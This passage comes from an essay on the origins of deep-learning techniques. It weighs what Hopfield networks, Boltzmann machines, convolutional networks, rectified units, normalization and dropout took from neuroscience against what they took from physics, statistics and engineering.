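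Patterns stored in the same weights interfere with one another. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five random patterns were almost always stable, but with 15, about half drifted to something quite different. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Physicists later calculated about 0.14, so a network of 1,000 units can hold roughly 140 random patterns. A network that keeps storing patterns beyond the limit loses all of them, unless old ones fade from the weights.

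### Magnets and neurons

Hopfield's energy function is the one physicists use for the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, with weights in place of the forces between atoms. If those forces are a random mixture of positive and negative, the material is a spin glass, and physicists already knew that spin glasses have many stable states. Physicists usually start with the forces and look for the stable states. As the physicist Haim Sompolinsky points out in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024), Hopfield instead started with the states he wanted and chose forces that would make them stable.

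Hopfield's network uses the units of McCulloch and Pitts, and its storage rule comes from Hebb's conjecture about synapses. Hopfield took that rule from earlier models of memory, which used linear units. A linear network given a mixture of two cues returns a mixture of two memories, whereas the thresholds in Hopfield's network make it settle on one.

Hopfield had units update at random times because there was no evidence of a clock that keeps all the brain's neurons in step. This timing affects whether the network settles. If two units with a weight of 1 between them start in opposite states and always update at once, they swap states for ever, whereas updating them one at a time lets them settle. But physicists already simulated magnets one atom at a time, so Hopfield could have got the same feature from either field.

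Hopfield assumed that the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. The proof that the network's energy always falls depends on this symmetry, which forces between atoms have but synapses do not. Hopfield knew this was a problem and ran simulations in which each pair of units had a connection in only one direction. The network made more errors but still settled into stable states.

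This fitted Hopfield's general aim of finding properties that do not depend on the details. He noted that sound waves travel in much the same way whatever the exact forces between the molecules. This is a good argument for his model, but it also implies that better measurements of neurons would not have improved the model much. Hopfield needed to know little more than that neurons are numerous, richly interconnected and roughly all-or-none.

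### The Boltzmann machine

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski saw a different use for such a network. Sejnowski had done his doctorate under Hopfield. Hinton had started in experimental psychology, but *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, mentions that his doctoral adviser was the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, whose papers on memory Hopfield had cited. Hinton and Sejnowski wanted the network to interpret images. A line drawing of a cube, for example, can be seen as a solid object in two ways, and they hoped that each interpretation would be a valley in the energy.

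In their first paper on Boltzmann machines, *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) argued that the brain seems to get its power from working in parallel rather than from fast components. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) gave the full account in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, making two main changes to Hopfield's network.

They made the units random. A Hopfield network stops in the nearest valley, which is right for a memory but wrong for an interpretation, since a better one may lie over the next hill. In a Boltzmann machine, a unit switches on with probability

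p = 1/(1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is how much lower the energy is with the unit on than with it off, and T is a "temperature". If ΔE is 2, the unit switches on 88% of the time at T = 1 but only 62% of the time at T = 4. Starting hot and cooling slowly lets the network climb out of poor valleys early on and settle in a good one later. Ackley and his colleagues adapted this from a 1953 method for simulating materials and from more recent work that applied the method to engineering problems.

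Boltzmann machines also added hidden units, which receive no data directly. These units let the network represent rules such as "an even number of these three units must be on", which weights between pairs of visible units cannot express.

If the network runs long enough at a fixed temperature, each state turns up with a probability given by a formula named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

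P(s) ∝ e^(−E/T)

The learning rule follows from this formula. The aim is for the network, running freely, to produce patterns as often as they occur in the data. Because each weight appears in only one term of the energy, the gradient for that weight depends only on the two units it connects:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free)

Here ε is the step size, and states are 0 or 1, so ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ is the fraction of the time that both units are on. The program measures this fraction twice, first with the visible units held to examples from the data and then with the network running freely. If the two units are on together 60% of the time with data and 40% without, the weight goes up by 0.2ε. The first term is Hebb's rule. Neither Hebb nor any physiologist had proposed the second term, which weakens connections between units that are on together while the network runs freely. That term comes from the requirement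 that the probabilities of all the states add up to one.

In one test, two groups of four visible units were connected to each other only through two hidden units. One unit in each group was on at a time, so the network had to learn a two-digit code for four messages. It succeeded in all 250 runs, with a median of 110 learning cycles, though one run took 1,810. With eight visible units in each group and three hidden units, it found a complete code in only 16 of 20 runs of 4,000 cycles. Each cycle required the network to settle many times, and Ackley and his colleagues admitted that learning was very slow.

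In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) recalled that he and Sejnowski were "completely convinced it must be how the brain works" and expected a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine. They had some reason to think so, since a synapse could apply their learning rule using only the activity of the two cells it joins, with no errors travelling backwards. But the rule still needs equal weights in both directions, and it was slow, and people came to use backpropagation instead.

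### Pretraining and its abandonment

In the 2000s, researchers returned to the Boltzmann machine to fix a weakness in backpropagation. The S-shaped activation function used in 1980s networks has a slope of at most 0.25, so an error signal passing back through five layers can shrink to a thousandth of its size unless large weights compensate. The layers nearest the input then learn almost nothing.

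Hinton had found that learning becomes much faster if connections run only between hidden and visible units. In this "restricted" Boltzmann machine, the program can update all the hidden units in one step. It then reconstructs the data once and compares the reconstruction with the original, which is quicker than letting the network run freely for a long time. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh used such machines to train a deep network one layer at a time. The first machine learned from the data, the second from the activity of the first machine's hidden units, and so on upwards. Researchers could then treat the stack as an ordinary network and fine-tune it with backpropagation. Hinton and his co-authors still counted it as an advantage that each change to a "synapse" depended only on the two neurons it joined.

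In 2009 two of Hinton's students used pretraining to beat existing methods at recognizing fragments of speech, and by 2012 Google was using a system based on it on Android phones. But by then researchers were finding they didn't need it. They learned to choose the spread of the random starting weights so that signals neither shrank away nor grew out of control as they passed through the layers. They replaced the S-shaped curve with rectified units, which pass positive sums on unchanged. Larger labelled datasets reduced the benefit of learning without labels first, and graphics chips made long training runs practical. Today's language models also go through a stage called pretraining, but it trains all the layers together by backpropagation.

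Hinton calls restricted Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes", because they helped the field through a transition and were then no longer needed. It's hard to know how much they sped up deep learning. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that it was arguable whether graphics chips would have led to deep learning anyway, but that the excitement had drawn in new students and changed how people thought. If he is right, the Boltzmann machine mattered mainly because it persuaded people that deep networks could work. The usual way of training deep networks uses none of its machinery, whether from physics or from the brain.

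### An equivalence found afterwards

Hopfield's own network seems at first to have done better, because its modern form contains the same computation as the transformer. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the old energy with

E = −Σ F(match)

where "match" is the overlap between the current state and a stored pattern, and the sum runs over the patterns. If F squares the match, this is essentially the 1982 network. Higher powers make the valleys narrower, so that many more fit. They also take the model further from biology, since with a third power three neurons would have to meet at a single synapse. (Krotov and Hopfield later showed that extra hidden neurons with ordinary synapses could have the same effect.)

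Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, used an exponential version and let the states take any value. The update becomes

new state = Σ softmax(β × match) × pattern

Softmax multiplies each score by β, raises e to the power of the result, and divides by the total so the weights add up to one. A larger β favours the best match more strongly. If three stored patterns match the current state with scores of 4, 2 and 0, Hopfield's 1982 rule would weight them 4 to 2 to 0. Softmax with β = 1 gives the best one 87% of the weight, the second 12% and the third under 2%. This lets the network tell apart a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of units, and it usually retrieves a pattern in one step. With a particular β and learned matrices applied to the inputs and the output, this is the same computation as attention in transformers.

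The transformer does not descend from the Hopfield network, although the match between them is real. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, three years before Ramsauer and colleagues derived their rule, and does not cite Hopfield. The 2016 paper came before the transformer, but it used powers rather than softmax. The two computations also serve different purposes, since a Hopfield network stores its patterns in its weights, whereas the "patterns" in a transformer's attention are the words of the text it is processing. Softmax explains part of the resemblance, because it has the same form as Boltzmann's formula and people in many fields use it to turn scores into proportions.

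The equivalence may still be useful because it lets physicists apply their methods to attention, and they are extending it. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) cites several recent papers that treat diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as associative memories. Like attention, diffusion models were developed before they were interpreted this way. The 1982 network has also been applied in biology. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* describes its use in modeling how cells acquire their identity, how structures assemble themselves and how the hippocampus represents places.

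### The 2024 Nobel Prize

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with neural networks. In its press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited them with using "tools from physics" and described the technology as "originally inspired by the structure of the brain". The committee's longer *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) shows in detail, with equations, what the work took from physics, but identifies little that it took from the brain beyond McCulloch and Pitts's neuron and Hebb's rule.

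A physics committee has a reason to stress the physics, and neuroscientists were happy to claim the same prize for their field. Fellous (2024), in an editorial in Biological Cybernetics, wrote that work in computational neuroscience and AI had never been recognized so clearly. The original papers are better evidence than either group's account, and they mostly support the committee. Hopfield, and later Ackley and his colleagues, took specific equations from the theory of magnets or gases, while what they took from neuroscience was general facts that were decades old.

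Others objected that the prize went to the wrong people. Juergen Schmidhuber (2025), in *IAIFI Research Panel*, called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and said that the laureates had republished methods that Shun-ichi Amari in Japan and Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Grossberg (2024), in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, complained that the prize was for models the laureates "did not discover", including his own. The physicist Sara Solla replied by email that Grossberg was deliberately ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, and he answered her publicly.

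The complaint about priority has substance, but the charge of plagiarism goes well beyond the evidence, since people in this field often reinvented methods, as they did with backpropagation. Amari published a closely related network in 1972. Hopfield cited two of Amari's later papers but not that one, while the Nobel committee's own account lists it, along with work by Kaoru Nakano and William Little. Amari and Nakano were engineers, Little was a physicist, and Grossberg had trained in psychology and mathematics. They were all trying to explain how a brain remembers, using methods from the fields they had trained in. With so many people working on this problem, some form of associative network would almost certainly have existed without Hopfield, though it might not have attracted so many physicists.

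## How much of the convolutional network came from the visual cortex?

Hopfield needed only very general facts about neurons. The convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, owes more to particular experiments. Its forerunner was based on recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that first receives signals from the eyes. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition in the 2010s, so they are the best candidate for a mechanism that engineers copied from a brain circuit.

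### Simple and complex cells

*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reported on 303 cells in 40 anaesthetized cats. Hubel and Wiesel lowered a fine tungsten electrode into each cat's visual cortex and projected spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen in front of the cat until they found what made a cell fire. A cell's receptive field is the area in which light affects it. At earlier stages of the visual pathway, receptive fields are round, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects. Hubel and Wiesel found no such fields among the cortical cells.

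They called 233 of the cells "simple". A simple cell's field has excitatory and inhibitory areas side by side, with straight boundaries between them. Light on an excitatory area makes the cell fire, light on an inhibitory area suppresses it, and light on both has little effect. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was a slit of light that just covered the central strip. The slit had to be in the right place and at the right angle. Turning it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response.

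The other 70 cells were "complex". They also needed a stimulus with a particular orientation, but its position mattered much less. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees wide.

Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells with the same orientation but slightly different positions, and fires when any of them does. They had no direct evidence for this wiring and warned readers not to take their diagrams literally. They also suggested that it might help an animal recognize a shape wherever it falls on the retina. If complex cells fed into higher-order cells, those cells could respond to a shape in many positions, and the brain would not need thousands of separate detectors for each shape.

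### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, turned this suggestion into a program. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. Most character-reading machines of the time had a similar weakness, so engineers centred each character first. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) described a network that didn't need this step.

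The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. Each S-cell detects a feature in a small patch of the layer below. Each C-cell receives signals from S-cells that detect the same feature in neighbouring positions, and responds strongly if at least one of them is active. Fukushima stacked three pairs of these layers. In a network trained on letters, an S-cell in the first pair might detect the peak of an "A", and one in the second pair might detect the peak together with the strokes below it. A C-cell at the top would respond to the whole letter anywhere in the image.

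Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, each 20 times and in random positions, on a grid of 16 by 16 points. Each digit came to activate only one cell in the last layer, even when he moved the digit, distorted it somewhat or added noise. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only if he tuned it carefully.

Fukushima clearly borrowed from Hubel and Wiesel. He cited their papers and drew a diagram that matched each layer of his network to a stage in their account of the visual system. He kept their hierarchy even after physiologists found evidence against it. He acknowledged that it "does not hold in its original form", because some complex cells receive signals that have not passed through simple cells. But he thought it still described the main flow of information.

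### Backpropagation and ImageNet

The neocognitron learned without labelled examples, by strengthening connections to whichever cells responded most. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a similar network by backpropagation, and described it in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989). They trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo post office, along with 2,549 printed ones. Layers of feature detectors alternated with layers that averaged small blocks of their outputs, and a final layer gave the answer. After three days of training on a workstation, the network misclassified 3.4% of the test digits.

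By this point the biology was less prominent. Le Cun and colleagues called their design "reminiscent" of the neocognitron but did not cite Hubel and Wiesel. They credited the idea of making units share weights to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and justified it by arguing that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. The group's journal article from the same year, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), likewise attributes the design to "constraints from the task domain".

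LeCun later gave biology more credit. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described LeNet-5, a larger network used in a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. They wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells had inspired the alternation of layers. But they also traced the use of small patches to the perceptron, which they said had appeared at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's work. The perceptron was not a wholly separate source, since Rosenblatt had mentioned physiological evidence for local connections.

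The result that won over most of computer vision came in 2012. ImageNet's annual contest provided about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It had five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones, with 60 million parameters, and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. (It also used normalization and dropout, which have their own disputed links to biology.)

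Krizhevsky and colleagues justified convolution on the grounds that the statistics of photographs are much the same everywhere in the image and that pixels depend mostly on their neighbours. In a prologue to the reprint, they acknowledged that neuroscientists and psychologists had proposed a hierarchy of feature detectors, but added that these researchers had no idea how it could be learned. They blamed the long wait for good results on a shortage of labelled data and computing power.

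### Identical copies

Gershman's objection that these networks contradicted the physiology is mainly about weight sharing. In a convolutional layer, all the units that detect a given feature have identical receptive fields, shifted across the image. But in Hubel and Wiesel's first study, in 1959, some simple cells had symmetrical flanks and others lopsided ones, and the fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees in size. Gershman adds that a 1974 study, which Fukushima did not cite, found that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

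The conflict was already visible in Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, which Fukushima did cite. They emphasized that receptive fields tend to grow with distance from the centre of gaze and that they differ in size even at a single location.

Copying the same weights exactly across an image greatly reduces the number of parameters a network has to learn. The first layer of LeNet-5 turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into maps of 28 by 28 units, each of which sees a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Each unit needs 25 weights, one for every pixel it sees, and one adjustable offset. The 784 units in a map would need 20,384 parameters if each unit had its own, but they need only 26 because they all share the same ones.

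| Design of the map | Parameters to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Every unit sees the whole image | 784 × (1,024 + 1) = 803,600 |
| Every unit sees its own 5 by 5 patch | 784 × (25 + 1) = 20,384 |
| All units share the weights of one patch | 25 + 1 = 26 |

Restricting each unit to a patch, as the cortex does, reduces the number of parameters by a factor of about 39. Making all the units share their weights exactly, which the cortex does not do, reduces it by a further factor of 784. A network with fewer parameters can learn from fewer examples, so this supports Gershman's view that weight sharing, though biologically implausible, was very important in practice.

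But the first layer is a favourable case for this argument. Later maps are smaller, so sharing saves less, and the last layers usually share nothing. Le Cun's 1989 network as a whole had 98,442 connections and 2,578 independent parameters, so sharing reduced the number of parameters by a factor of about 38. For LeNet-5, with 345,308 connections and about 60,000 parameters, the factor was less than six. Locality also reduces the amount of calculation, whereas sharing only reduces the number of weights to be learned.

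Weight sharing might also be seen as a simplified version of something in the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel found that the cortex represents each small region of the visual field repeatedly, once for each orientation. An engineer could easily conclude that every part of an image should get the same set of detectors. But the brain has to build each detector separately, and nobody had found a way for one synapse to copy the changes in another. In the neocognitron, when one S-cell learned, the program made the same change to all the others in its group. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses behave like this. His evidence was that severed connections between eye and brain grow back in an orderly way in fish and amphibians, which doesn't show that synapses can copy each other's changes.

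The objection is right about weight sharing, but Fukushima still took the hierarchy, the small receptive fields and the pooling of neighbouring detectors from physiology. Later designers kept all three but left out much of what Hubel and Wiesel had recorded, such as cells' preferences for one eye or for movement in one direction. Gershman allows that the visual system's complexity might contain untapped ideas for AI, since models based on simple and complex cells explain surprisingly little of the activity in the visual cortex. But he doubts that more recordings alone would reveal them.

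### Could signal processing have supplied the design?

Convolution was a standard operation in engineering long before 1980, and there is a short argument from the task to weight sharing. Suppose an engineer wants the map of detected features to move one pixel to the right whenever the image does, and otherwise to stay the same. Each unit must then respond to the moved image exactly as its left-hand neighbour responded to the original. For this to hold for every image, the two units must have the same weights. Repeating the argument across the map gives a single set of weights for the whole image, which is a convolution. (Units at the edges need separate treatment.)

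A similar argument supports small patches. LeCun and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that a fully connected network makes no use of the layout of its input, so it would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so ignoring the layout throws away useful information. LeCun and colleagues also had a practical reason for pooling. Knowing roughly where the corner of a 7 is helps to recognize the digit, but the corner's exact position varies from writer to writer.

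These arguments are convincing now, but engineers do not seem to have acted on them in 1980. Although they knew about convolution, their character readers still relied on centring the character. They lacked the idea of stacking layers of detectors and pooling, which Fukushima got from physiology.

Speech recognition offers a partial check on whether convolutional networks depended on studies of the visual cortex, which has no obvious bearing on speech. Researchers recognized speech sounds with time-delay networks, which are one-dimensional convolutional networks that share weights across moments in time instead of positions in an image. Some of these networks had no pooling. They were not an independent invention, though, because they grew out of the same neural-network research, and Fukushima had already suggested in 1980 that his principle would work for speech. My best guess from this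 history is that convolutional networks would still have been invented without Hubel and Wiesel, but some years later.

### Vision transformers

Engineers have since tested whether image recognition needs the cortical layout. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a transformer designed for text to images, changing it as little as possible. They cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and treated the patches like words in a sentence. Every layer, including the first, can combine information from all the patches. The network has no pooling between layers, and at the start of training it has no information about which patches are next to each other.

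When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong measures against overfitting, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points lower than convolutional networks of similar size. It caught up when trained on 303 million images. After further training on ImageNet, its largest version classified 88.55% of the test images correctly, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. The transformer also needed only about a quarter of the computing time. Another convolutional network had reached about 88.5%, but it used almost five times as much computing as the transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning the assumptions built into a design. They cautioned that the training procedure, and not only the design, might have affected the computing time.

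That caution was justified. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) cites later work in which older convolutional networks, retrained with modern procedures, were about as accurate as vision transformers. *SpiderNets* (2025) used several networks to predict how much fear people would feel at a picture. The two with the lowest estimated error bounds were a transformer and ConvNeXt V2, a modernized convolutional network. So the transformer results show that an image recognizer doesn't need the cortical layout, but not that the layout makes a well-trained network worse.

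The convolutional layout still helps when data are scarce. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks beat ordinary vision transformers when both start from scratch or have limited data for initial training. According to *X-Distill* (2026), convolutional networks remain popular in fields such as medical diagnosis and factory inspection, where large labelled collections are often unavailable. Transformers can narrow this gap if they are first trained on a huge general collection of images. In the fear study, which had only a few hundred labelled pictures, medium-sized transformers trained this way offered the best balance between accuracy and computation.

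*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) says that designs with fewer assumptions about images generally need more data and computing power to compensate. It also denies that the efficiency of convolutional networks came from "a vague resemblance to the brain". The vision transformer supports this denial. It dropped local receptive fields and pooling, both of which Fukushima had taken from the cortex, but kept the assumption that contradicts how the cortex works, by applying the same learned weights to every patch.

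With enough photographs, a vision transformer can learn some of the locality that Fukushima took from research on the cat's visual cortex. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) describes how parts of the original vision transformer learned to attend mainly to nearby patches, apparently doing the job of a convolutional network's early layers. This local attention was less pronounced when the designers put convolutional layers in front of the transformer.

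## Are rectified units, normalization, dropout and sparse coding biological ideas?

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest also used rectified units, a kind of normalization, and dropout. Engineers can add these techniques to almost any neural network, and people have proposed a biological explanation for each. Sparse coding came from research on vision, and a method derived from it now helps people study the insides of language models. Some of the biological explanations appeared in the original papers, and others came later.

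### Rectified units

A rectified unit passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

f(x) = max(0, x)

The rectified linear function is a reasonable rough description of a nerve cell, whose firing rate cannot fall below zero. *Rectified linear unit*, an encyclopedia article, traces the function to 1941, when the mathematician Alston Householder used it as an abstraction of biological networks. Fukushima (1969), in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, described a layered network intended as a first step towards reading handwriting. Its elements responded to dots, line segments at particular angles and the ends of lines, and he wrote that the visual systems of the cat and the monkey had suggested the design. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) credits him with the first rectified linear unit.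 *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* (2022) places the origin somewhere between Rosenblatt's 1962 book and Fukushima's work later that decade.

By the 1990s computational neuroscientists routinely used the function. In 2000 Richard Hahnloser and his colleagues used it in a silicon circuit modelled on the cortex. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) points out that they gave no reference for the equation, which suggests their readers already knew it.

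Machine-learning researchers adopted rectification about ten years later. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues, including LeCun, compared designs for recognizing objects and found that rectification, combined with normalization, mattered more than anything else they varied. They tried max(0, x) and also the absolute value, which gives the same response to a pattern and to its negative.

Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, reached the function through statistics. A unit in a Boltzmann machine is either on or off, so it cannot convey how strongly a feature is present. They replaced each unit with an endless series of copies that have the same weights but are progressively harder to switch on. With a total input of x, the expected number of copies that are on is

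σ(x − 0.5) + σ(x − 1.5) + σ(x − 2.5) + … ≈ log(1 + eˣ)

where σ is the usual S-shaped curve. For x = 2, both sides come to about 2.1. The right-hand side, now known as softplus, is a smoothed version of max(0, x), and they switched to the rectifier because it is faster to compute. They remarked in passing that the copies were more interesting "as models of real neurons", but the derivation doesn't depend on this. On pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds, a network with one hidden layer and no pretraining misclassified 17.8% with rectified units and 23.0% with binary ones. Pretraining only brought the binary network down to 18.7%.

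A year later, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) made the biological argument at length. It cited estimates that only 1 to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at the same time. A network of S-shaped units, by contrast, starts training with every unit half on. The paper also cited evidence that neurons in the cortex rarely fire at their maximum rate. A rectified unit can output exactly zero, and its output has no maximum. In a later interview, reproduced in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, Bengio said that one of his students was working with neuroscientists and that the group tried rectifiers "because they were more biologically plausible".

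The paper and the recollection agree, so this is one of the better-documented borrowings in deep learning. But biological plausibility was not a reliable guide to what would work. Glorot and his co-authors say in their abstract that the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 is more biologically plausible than tanh, a similar curve from −1 to 1, but that tanh trains better. Their own network was not very brain-like, since about half its units were active at the start. They also flipped the sign of half the units' outputs to balance them, and left readers to decide whether to see this as inhibitory neurons or as a numerical fix.

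They worried that the sharp corner at zero would interfere with training, so they tested softplus as well. These are the error rates without pretraining:

| Test | Rectifier | Tanh | Softplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.77% |
| Small colour photographs | 50.86% | 52.62% | 53.20% |
| Distorted characters | 32.64% | 36.46% | 35.48% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 16.40% | 19.29% | 17.68% |

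The rectifier did best on all four tests, and pretraining made little difference to it on the two largest.

The usual explanation is that rectified units avoid the shrinking error signals that made deep networks of S-shaped units hard to train. A rectified unit that is on has a slope of 1, so it does not weaken the signal, however many layers there are. A unit that is off passes no error signal back, but this does no harm as long as other units in its layer are on. Krizhevsky and his colleagues chose rectified units for speed. In their test, a small convolutional network learned six times faster with them than with tanh.

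Engineers would probably have adopted the rectifier within a year or two even if Bengio's student had never met a neuroscientist, since Nair and Hinton had already published it. (They did cite Hahnloser's work for some of its mathematical properties, so the two routes were not completely separate.)

Later engineers soon gave up the likeness to a firing rate. Fleuret, in *Deep learning / 6.2. Rectifiers*, lists a 2015 variant whose output goes below zero for negative inputs. Many current language models use x·σ(x), which equals −0.27 at x = −1. They usually combine it with a gate, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs

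g·σ(g) × u

which can be strongly negative. Noam Shazeer, who introduced this version at Google in 2020, had no explanation for why it worked better. He wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

### Normalization

In 1992 the neuroscientist David Heeger proposed a model to explain a puzzle about simple cells in the visual cortex. As the contrast of a pattern increases, a cell's response levels off, but it levels off at a lower rate if the pattern is at the wrong angle for that cell. The cell therefore can't simply be reaching its maximum rate. Heeger suggested that each cell's response is divided by the activity of its neighbours:

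Rᵢ = Aᵢ² / (s² + ΣAⱼ²)

Here A is the input that drives a cell, s is a constant, and the sum runs over a pool of cells that includes the cell itself. Suppose s is 1 and the two cells in the pool have inputs of 3 and 1. Their responses are 9/11 and 1/11, or 0.82 and 0.09. Doubling the contrast doubles both inputs but raises the responses only to 0.88 and 0.10. Both cells have nearly levelled off, and the first still responds nine times as strongly as the second.

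The 2012 ImageNet network used a similar formula:

bᵢ = aᵢ / (k + αΣaⱼ²)^β

The sum covered five feature maps at the same position in the image. Krizhevsky and his colleagues described this as "a form of lateral inhibition inspired by the type found in real neurons", so they gave the biological explanation when they introduced the method. The likeness was loose, because the five maps were neighbours only in an arbitrary list, whereas neighbouring cells in the cortex tend to respond most strongly to similar angles. The team chose the constants by trial on held-out images and reported that the normalization lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

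The gain did not carry over to the next generation of networks. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman trained an 11-layer network on ImageNet with and without the normalization step. The error was 10.5% with it and 10.4% without it. Since the step also used extra memory and time, they left it out of their deeper networks. It may have helped the 2012 network, but copying lateral inhibition was not an advantage in general.

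Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced at Google in 2015, was much more successful. For each unit, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation s over a batch of training examples and computes

y = γ(x − μ)/s + β

where the network learns γ and β. (In practice a tiny constant keeps s from being zero.) Ioffe and Szegedy argued from statistics. While a network trains, every layer has to keep adjusting to changes in the layers below it, and they expected that steadier inputs would make this easier. Their network matched the accuracy of an earlier one in a fourteenth of the training steps. They also found that they no longer needed the 2012 style of normalization.

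Their explanation may well be wrong. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random noise after batch normalization to make the inputs unsteady again, and the network still trained well. They attributed the benefit to a smoother loss, which lets gradient descent take larger steps safely.

Layer normalization, by Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton (2016), takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single example. Their reasons were practical. Batch normalization works poorly with small batches and is awkward for networks that process sequences of varying length. Transformers use layer normalization or a simpler version that skips the mean and divides each value by the root mean square of the layer:

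yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √(mean of x²)

This is quite close to Heeger's formula, and Mengye Ren and colleagues showed in 2016 that one general equation for divisive normalization also covers batch and layer normalization. But engineers reached these methods independently, while trying to make training faster and more stable. The division may not be necessary. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues, again including LeCun, replaced it with a tanh curve applied to each value separately, and their transformers did about as well.

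### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. The program multiplies each unit's output by a number m that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise:

h′ = m × h

After training, dropout uses all the units but multiplies their outgoing weights by p, the probability that a unit was kept during training, so that the next layer receives the same total input on average. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Because any of the other units may be dropped during training, each unit has to learn something useful by itself.

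Hinton and four colleagues, including Krizhevsky, introduced dropout in 2012. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network trained without extra images or other special help was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units and limiting the size of the weights reduced this to about 130. Dropping a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

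Hinton and his colleagues justified dropout mainly on statistical grounds. Averaging the predictions of many networks usually beats relying on one, and dropout approximates an average over a vast number of networks that share their weights. They also drew an analogy with evolution. Sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work only in combination, so it favours genes that work well with many different genes. In a longer paper in 2014, the group presented this theory as a motivation for dropout. Hinton later told a different story, about a bank that kept moving its tellers around. He guessed that this made it harder for them to conspire against the bank, and realized that removing random units from a network would prevent conspiracies among the units.

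Neither story is about the brain. Yet The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists dropout among the ideas AI took from neuroscience and attributes it to synaptic failure. Synapses are unreliable, and an impulse often reaches one without any signal crossing. But dropout silences a whole unit rather than one connection, and it is normally turned off after training, while synapses keep failing after an animal has learned its task. In 2013 Li Wan and colleagues published a version that drops single connections, which is closer to synaptic failure, and presented it as a generalization of dropout.

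The same essay traces regularization, a group of methods that discourage overfitting, to homeostatic plasticity, the process by which neurons adjust their synapses to keep their activity within a normal range. This is even harder to believe, because statisticians have used one of the most common forms of regularization, a penalty on large weights, since 1970 under the name of ridge regression.

Dropout has become less important as datasets have grown. Ioffe and Szegedy found they could leave it out when they used batch normalization, and in 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, without dropout. A model that sees most of its training text only once has little chance to memorize it.

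### Sparse coding

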